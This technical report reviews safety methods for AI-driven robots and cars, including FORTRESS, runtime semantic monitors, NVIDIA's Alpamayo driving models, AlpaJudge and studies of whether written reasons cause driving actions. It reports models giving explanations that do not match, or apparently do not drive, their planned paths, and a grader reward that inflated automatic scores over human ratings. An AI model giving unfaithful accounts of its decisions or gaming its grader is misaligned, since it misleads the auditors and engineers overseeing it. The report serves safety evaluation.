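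During normal flight, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a phrase such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and marks the places that match. Another model lists the kinds of danger to expect in the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". These steps take about 4 to 16 seconds each, but they happen before an emergency, and the robot can store the results.

FORTRESS relies on a separate runtime monitor to detect when something is wrong. The robot then compares the embedding of each nearby place's description with those of the danger categories. It treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger category than nearly all known safe descriptions are. This check takes 0.011 seconds. A planner then searches for a path that avoids the unsafe places and leads to one of the stored landing sites, which took 1.3 seconds on average on the drone's own computer.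 If it finds no safe path, it tries another site.

The researchers tested the danger categories on a four-legged robot in a room under construction. A person alone or a ladder alone counted as safe, but a person standing on a ladder matched "Worker Injury", because the robot could knock the ladder over. The researchers also wrote test scenes for boats and road vehicles. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that were classified correctly. For comparison, the last row shows how o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored when asked whether each scene was safe.

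| Model | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A different embedding model did best in each of the three settings, and each time it beat o3-mini. A developer needs examples of danger to find out which model is best, and robots lack such examples. Using Voyage AI's embeddings in all three settings would give an average of 0.86, hardly better than o3-mini's 0.84.

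Balanced accuracy also gives missed dangers and false alarms equal weight. On the walking robot's data, Qwen2's embeddings missed 18% of the dangerous scenes and o3-mini missed only 5%, but the embeddings scored higher because they raised far fewer false alarms. They were also about 300 times faster, which matters when a planner has to check many places along a path.

For the planning test, the researchers simulated a drone over a city where people, fire engines and traffic cones were on some roofs. FORTRESS produced a safe landing plan in more than 90% of cases, and in the rest every roof had a hazard on it. A planner based on AESOP flew into dangerous areas because it avoided only collisions. Another system, which kept its distance from every object, often found no path.

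FORTRESS also has a theorem showing that if the planner adds a margin larger than the robot's worst steering error and plans in small enough steps, the robot will reach its goal without entering any area marked as unsafe. As with AESOP, the theorem assumes the model is right about what is unsafe.

So far, the landing sites must be stationary. Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work. A car on a motorway would often need such a goal.

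### Faster models and later systems

The delays measured in 2024 are now out of date. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA vision-language model small enough to run without a data centre. Unoptimised, it took about 25 seconds per frame on a high-end desktop graphics card. By storing its weights as four-bit numbers, using faster software and keeping the answers short, they cut this to about half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

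Accuracy is harder to fix. With a different four-bit format, the same model caught 47% of damaged roads in still photographs but only 10.6% of anomalies in video. A developer who tested the compressed model only on photographs would have missed how poorly it did on video. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) likewise reports that models that are only prompted often miss critical anomalies in driving scenes and raise false alarms. It instead presents a compact model trained on examples whose labels people have checked.

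Newer monitors for robots also try to predict failures. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movement. Each check takes about 0.18 seconds. Like AESOP, *ReAP* (2026) splits the work between two stages, a detector that takes about 0.01 seconds and a predictive check that takes 0.08 seconds. Both groups measured these times on data-centre processors, so a robot's own computer would probably be slower.

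Pavone, Sinha and Ganai have worked with Norwegian researchers on boats, where a delay of several seconds is easier to accept. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, which takes over after an alarm until a human operator on shore takes control. Software first draws several short paths on the camera image, all of them over open water. A vision-language model picks one or tells the boat to hold its position, and the operator can override it at any time.

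On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds achieved most of the scene understanding of slower models. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels suggesting that people may need more than 20 seconds to take over, so a 10-second response can be fast enough. Their system also kept the boat farther from fires than rules based only on geometry did. They ran the whole sequence on a real boat in a harbour, but tested the quick alarm, adapted from AESOP, on only a few examples.

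## Alpamayo: models that reason in words and drive

AESOP and FORTRESS use foundation models to recognise danger and prepare an escape, but conventional software still plans the robot's movements. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, the foundation model produces the driving path, so its mistakes can directly affect how the car drives. Alpamayo has no theorem like AESOP's to bound the consequences. Each Alpamayo model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and text and produces movements. It can also write a short reason for its next action.

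NVIDIA introduced the family's first reasoning model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper with 20 core contributors. Yan Wang and Wenjie Luo led the project, and according to the paper, Pavone "conceived, coordinated, and guided the overall effort". NVIDIA now calls the model Alpamayo 1.

### From camera images to a path

The version in the paper receives video from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent movement. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason uses these to write what the car should do and why, for example that it should slow down because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

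The action expert outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns these into a path that a car can follow. The expert finds the values by flow matching, starting from random numbers and adjusting them over five or ten steps until they resemble human driving. NVIDIA compared this method in simulation with generating the path piece by piece, as a language model generates words. Flow matching raised the average distance between at-fault events from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres and the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%.

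The whole model works through a fixed sequence:

$$[\text{images},\ \text{own motion},\ \text{reason},\ \text{path}]$$

Each item can depend on everything to its left. The written reason can therefore influence the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will, because the action expert also receives the images and the car's motion.

### How NVIDIA labelled the reasons

The model needs examples to learn to write reasons. The paper criticises earlier driving datasets for vague advice such as to be cautious, irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and reasons that refer to later events in the video that the driver could not yet have seen.

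NVIDIA's replacement is the Chain of Causation, a short text that links a driving decision to its visible causes. An annotator first watches the two seconds before the decision and notes what might influence it, such as a stopped car or a red light. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks what the driver did from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering. In the text, the annotator may cite only causes from the first two seconds. If the driver was reacting to something, the decision point is usually half a second before the car began to respond.

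The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. People verify roughly a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 produce the rest by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded 2,000 sampled labels by answering true-or-false questions about each, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form text. GPT-5 may overlook errors it tends to make itself, but its agreement with human graders suggests this is not a large problem.

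A more basic limit is that the labels are an observer's best guess at why the drivers acted, since nobody asked the drivers. The model therefore learns to write plausible explanations of human driving, which is not the same as learning to report what causes its own decisions.

### Rewarding agreement between words and movement

After learning from these examples, the model often planned a path that didn't match what it had written. It might write that the car should stop and then move off again, but plan a path in which the car never moved off. NVIDIA tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

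The score has three parts. A separate reasoning model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A set of rules translates the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and gives one point if they match the text and none if they do not. The third part rewards paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and feel smooth. NVIDIA added the parts one at a time to a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

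| Training | Grade for reasons | Words match path | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons improved the explanations but made them less accurate as descriptions of the path, which a developer who looked only at the grades would have missed. The final model still failed the matching test in about one case in six. Most of the drop in close encounters came from the safety reward rather than the matching reward.

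### Driving with and without reasons

NVIDIA's fairest comparison is between two copies of the same model, one trained to write reasons and the other trained only to produce paths. In the open-loop test, each copy proposed six paths for a recorded scene, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. On difficult scenes, the average distance was 0.87 metres with reasons and 0.99 without, an improvement of about 12%. A third copy, which wrote only a list of manoeuvres, reached 0.93 metres, so about half of the gain came without any explanation of causes.

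NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator, with 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of scenarios, and the copy without reasons did so in 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper's abstract presents as a 25% reduction. But one percentage point is less than one scenario in 75, and both figures have error margins of two or three points. The distance between at-fault events rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not show how they would have reacted to its driving.

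NVIDIA then put the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. The paper gives no distance or number of trips, so the demonstration shows that the model can control a real car but not how often it fails. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, including 70 milliseconds to write the reason.

Researchers elsewhere have since built models that drive well without writing out their reasoning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one with 68 million parameters that beat Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1 has about 150 times as many parameters and learned from 80,000 hours of driving, while the smaller model trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public data. Seven of those hours came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped. Applied Intuition's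 *NoRD* describes another such model, which performs competitively on two other benchmarks with 60% less data than models that reason at length.

These results weaken the case that a car needs written reasons to drive well. They don't contradict NVIDIA's comparison, since written reasons may help one model while a better design or training method helps another more.

### Alpamayo 2 Edge

In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) still described the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres, not as software for the car. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). Developers use it to label driving data and train smaller models.

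In their November post for NVIDIA, Pavone and Ivanovic introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with about 2 billion parameters that runs on the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path. In that time, a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers about 5 to 6 metres. The model is faster than AESOP's large models, which needed seconds, but slower than the 100 milliseconds that the Alpamayo-R1 paper gave as the usual requirement for real-time driving.

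The model saves time by writing reasons only when needed. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese technology press article, explains that in routine driving the model outputs a single marker in place of a reason, but still processes the images and plans a path. The model learned from training data when to omit the reason, and NVIDIA has not described any separate detector that checks this choice.

AESOP, by contrast, has a separate monitor that decides when a scene needs more reasoning. If Alpamayo 2 Edge mistakes a truck carrying traffic lights for ordinary traffic, it may write nothing, leaving engineers who investigate the incident without an explanation.

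NVIDIA also trained the model by closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and learns from the consequences. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes the company's software for this, AlpaGym, which includes simulated road users that react to the car. The final model performed 48.9% better in closed-loop tests than the best version without this training.

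The 48.9% probably refers to the average distance between at-fault accidents or departures from the road. 雷峰网 reports that the final model averaged about 15.15 kilometres over 875 AlpaSim scenarios, each run three times. If the 48.9% is an improvement in this distance, the earlier version averaged about 10.2 kilometres.

Such a result may be based on few events. If each run lasted 20 seconds at an average of 36 km/h, the test covered about 525 kilometres and included about 35 accidents or departures, or one every 15 kilometres. That would be a terrible record for a human driver, but simulated scenarios can be harder than everyday roads. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting crashes.

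### Grading the reasons with AlpaJudge

A smaller model may also reason less well, so NVIDIA needed a way to measure the quality of its reasons. AlpaJudge is a model that grades them, and its developers calibrated it against human judgements. One version compares a reason with an expert's text but doesn't use the scene, so it can't check whether either text is true. The other uses the front-camera images and the car's manoeuvres before and after the decision instead of an expert's text. It bases 60% of the grade on whether the stated action is safe and matches what the car did, and 40% on whether the reason fits the scene, leaves out nothing important and makes causal sense.

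An experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super shows why the human calibration matters. According to 雷峰網, training with another grader as the reward raised the model's automatic grade by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge as the reward, the automatic grade rose by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%.

AlpaJudge can't act as a runtime monitor in this form because the version that takes the scene as input also needs the car's next actions. It also grades whether a reason is good without establishing whether that reason affected the car.

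### Do the reasons cause the movement?

Suppose an Alpamayo model comes up behind the truck, writes that the traffic lights are cargo, and holds its speed. An engineer can't be sure from this that the model understood the scene. It may have held its speed only because cars on motorways usually do, and it may brake for the next such truck while giving an equally sensible reason. Researchers call a written reason faithful if it reflects what produced the action.

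NVIDIA's matching score can't show whether a model's words affect its path, because the model can score well by fitting its words to a path it would have chosen anyway. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns of such rationalisation. A better test is to change the words and see whether the path changes too.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) does this with Alpamayo 1.5. Its researchers replaced the model's written reason with texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths stayed nearly identical. The researchers concluded that the model plans from the images and the car's recent motion, and called the written reasons "functionally decorative".

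Another benchmark, VLADriveBench, also altered the reasons of driving models, this time in the simulator CARLA, but got the opposite result for Alpamayo. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports the benchmark's finding that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons causally shape its actions, while those of a rival model, ORION, do not.

It isn't clear why the two tests give different results for the same model. CARLA's artificial images look unlike real video, which might lead a model to rely more on text. But *CausalDriveBench* found that text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any of its set-ups, including ones that withheld the images. Small effects might also add up in a simulator, where each slight change of path alters the next scene. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, it would be unwise to treat the model's reasons as a record of why it acted.

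Changing the text is also an imperfect test. A model may ignore a planted reason because it plainly contradicts the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that changes the scene instead. If the model writes that it is slowing for a cyclist, the researchers remove the cyclist from the image and let the model produce a new reason and path. If the model still slows down, the cyclist was probably not the cause, or at least not the only one.

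Training might make reasons more faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that a model receives when its reason makes it more confident in its path than it would be without the reason. Another version compares the model's reason with a text that implies a different manoeuvre. Unlike NVIDIA's matching reward, these rewards encourage the model to use its reason when choosing a path. They don't ensure that the reason is true, so a model could learn to follow mistaken reasons more closely.

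A written reason may help reveal errors even when it is unfaithful. *Drive the Thoughts* studies a runtime monitor that checks whether the written reason and the planned path agree. If the reason calls for giving way but the path has the car speeding up, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor will miss any hazard that neither accounts for.

### Halos and the state of deployment

In a car, Alpamayo is one part of a larger system. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes Halos, the company's safety system, as hardware, software, tools and models that cover both the data centre and the car. A newer part, Halos Safe, combines results from simulation, hardware tests, road trials and cars already in use. Potter reports that regulators should be able to trace each piece of safety evidence to a specific test. NVIDIA developed the evaluation procedures with dSpace, IVEX and the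 German inspection company TÜV Rheinland.

The dispute about faithfulness matters because NVIDIA also proposes to use Alpamayo's written reasons in Halos safety validation, and presents them on its *LLM Info* page as a way to audit the model's decisions. If the reasons don't affect the path, an auditor who finds them sensible has learned little about how the car will behave next time.

The second set of driving software that Pavone recommends for level 4 cars would avoid this problem, because it could ignore the text and check the planned path against the measured positions of other vehicles. It would probably stop the car from driving into a wall, but it may help less with hazards that depend on meaning, such as the burning building in the air taxi case.

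Most of the European projects that build on NVIDIA's hardware still need regulatory approval. Potter reports that Bolt, a ride-hailing company, wants at least 25,000 Lucid cars capable of level 4 driving and plans to use NVIDIA's Alpamayo software in them. Bolt intends to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027 if regulators agree, with Germany to follow. Einride is using the same NVIDIA hardware platform, with Alpamayo and Halos, to develop driverless freight trucks. In December, NVIDIA (2026) published instructions for using Alpamayo to guide other mobile robots.
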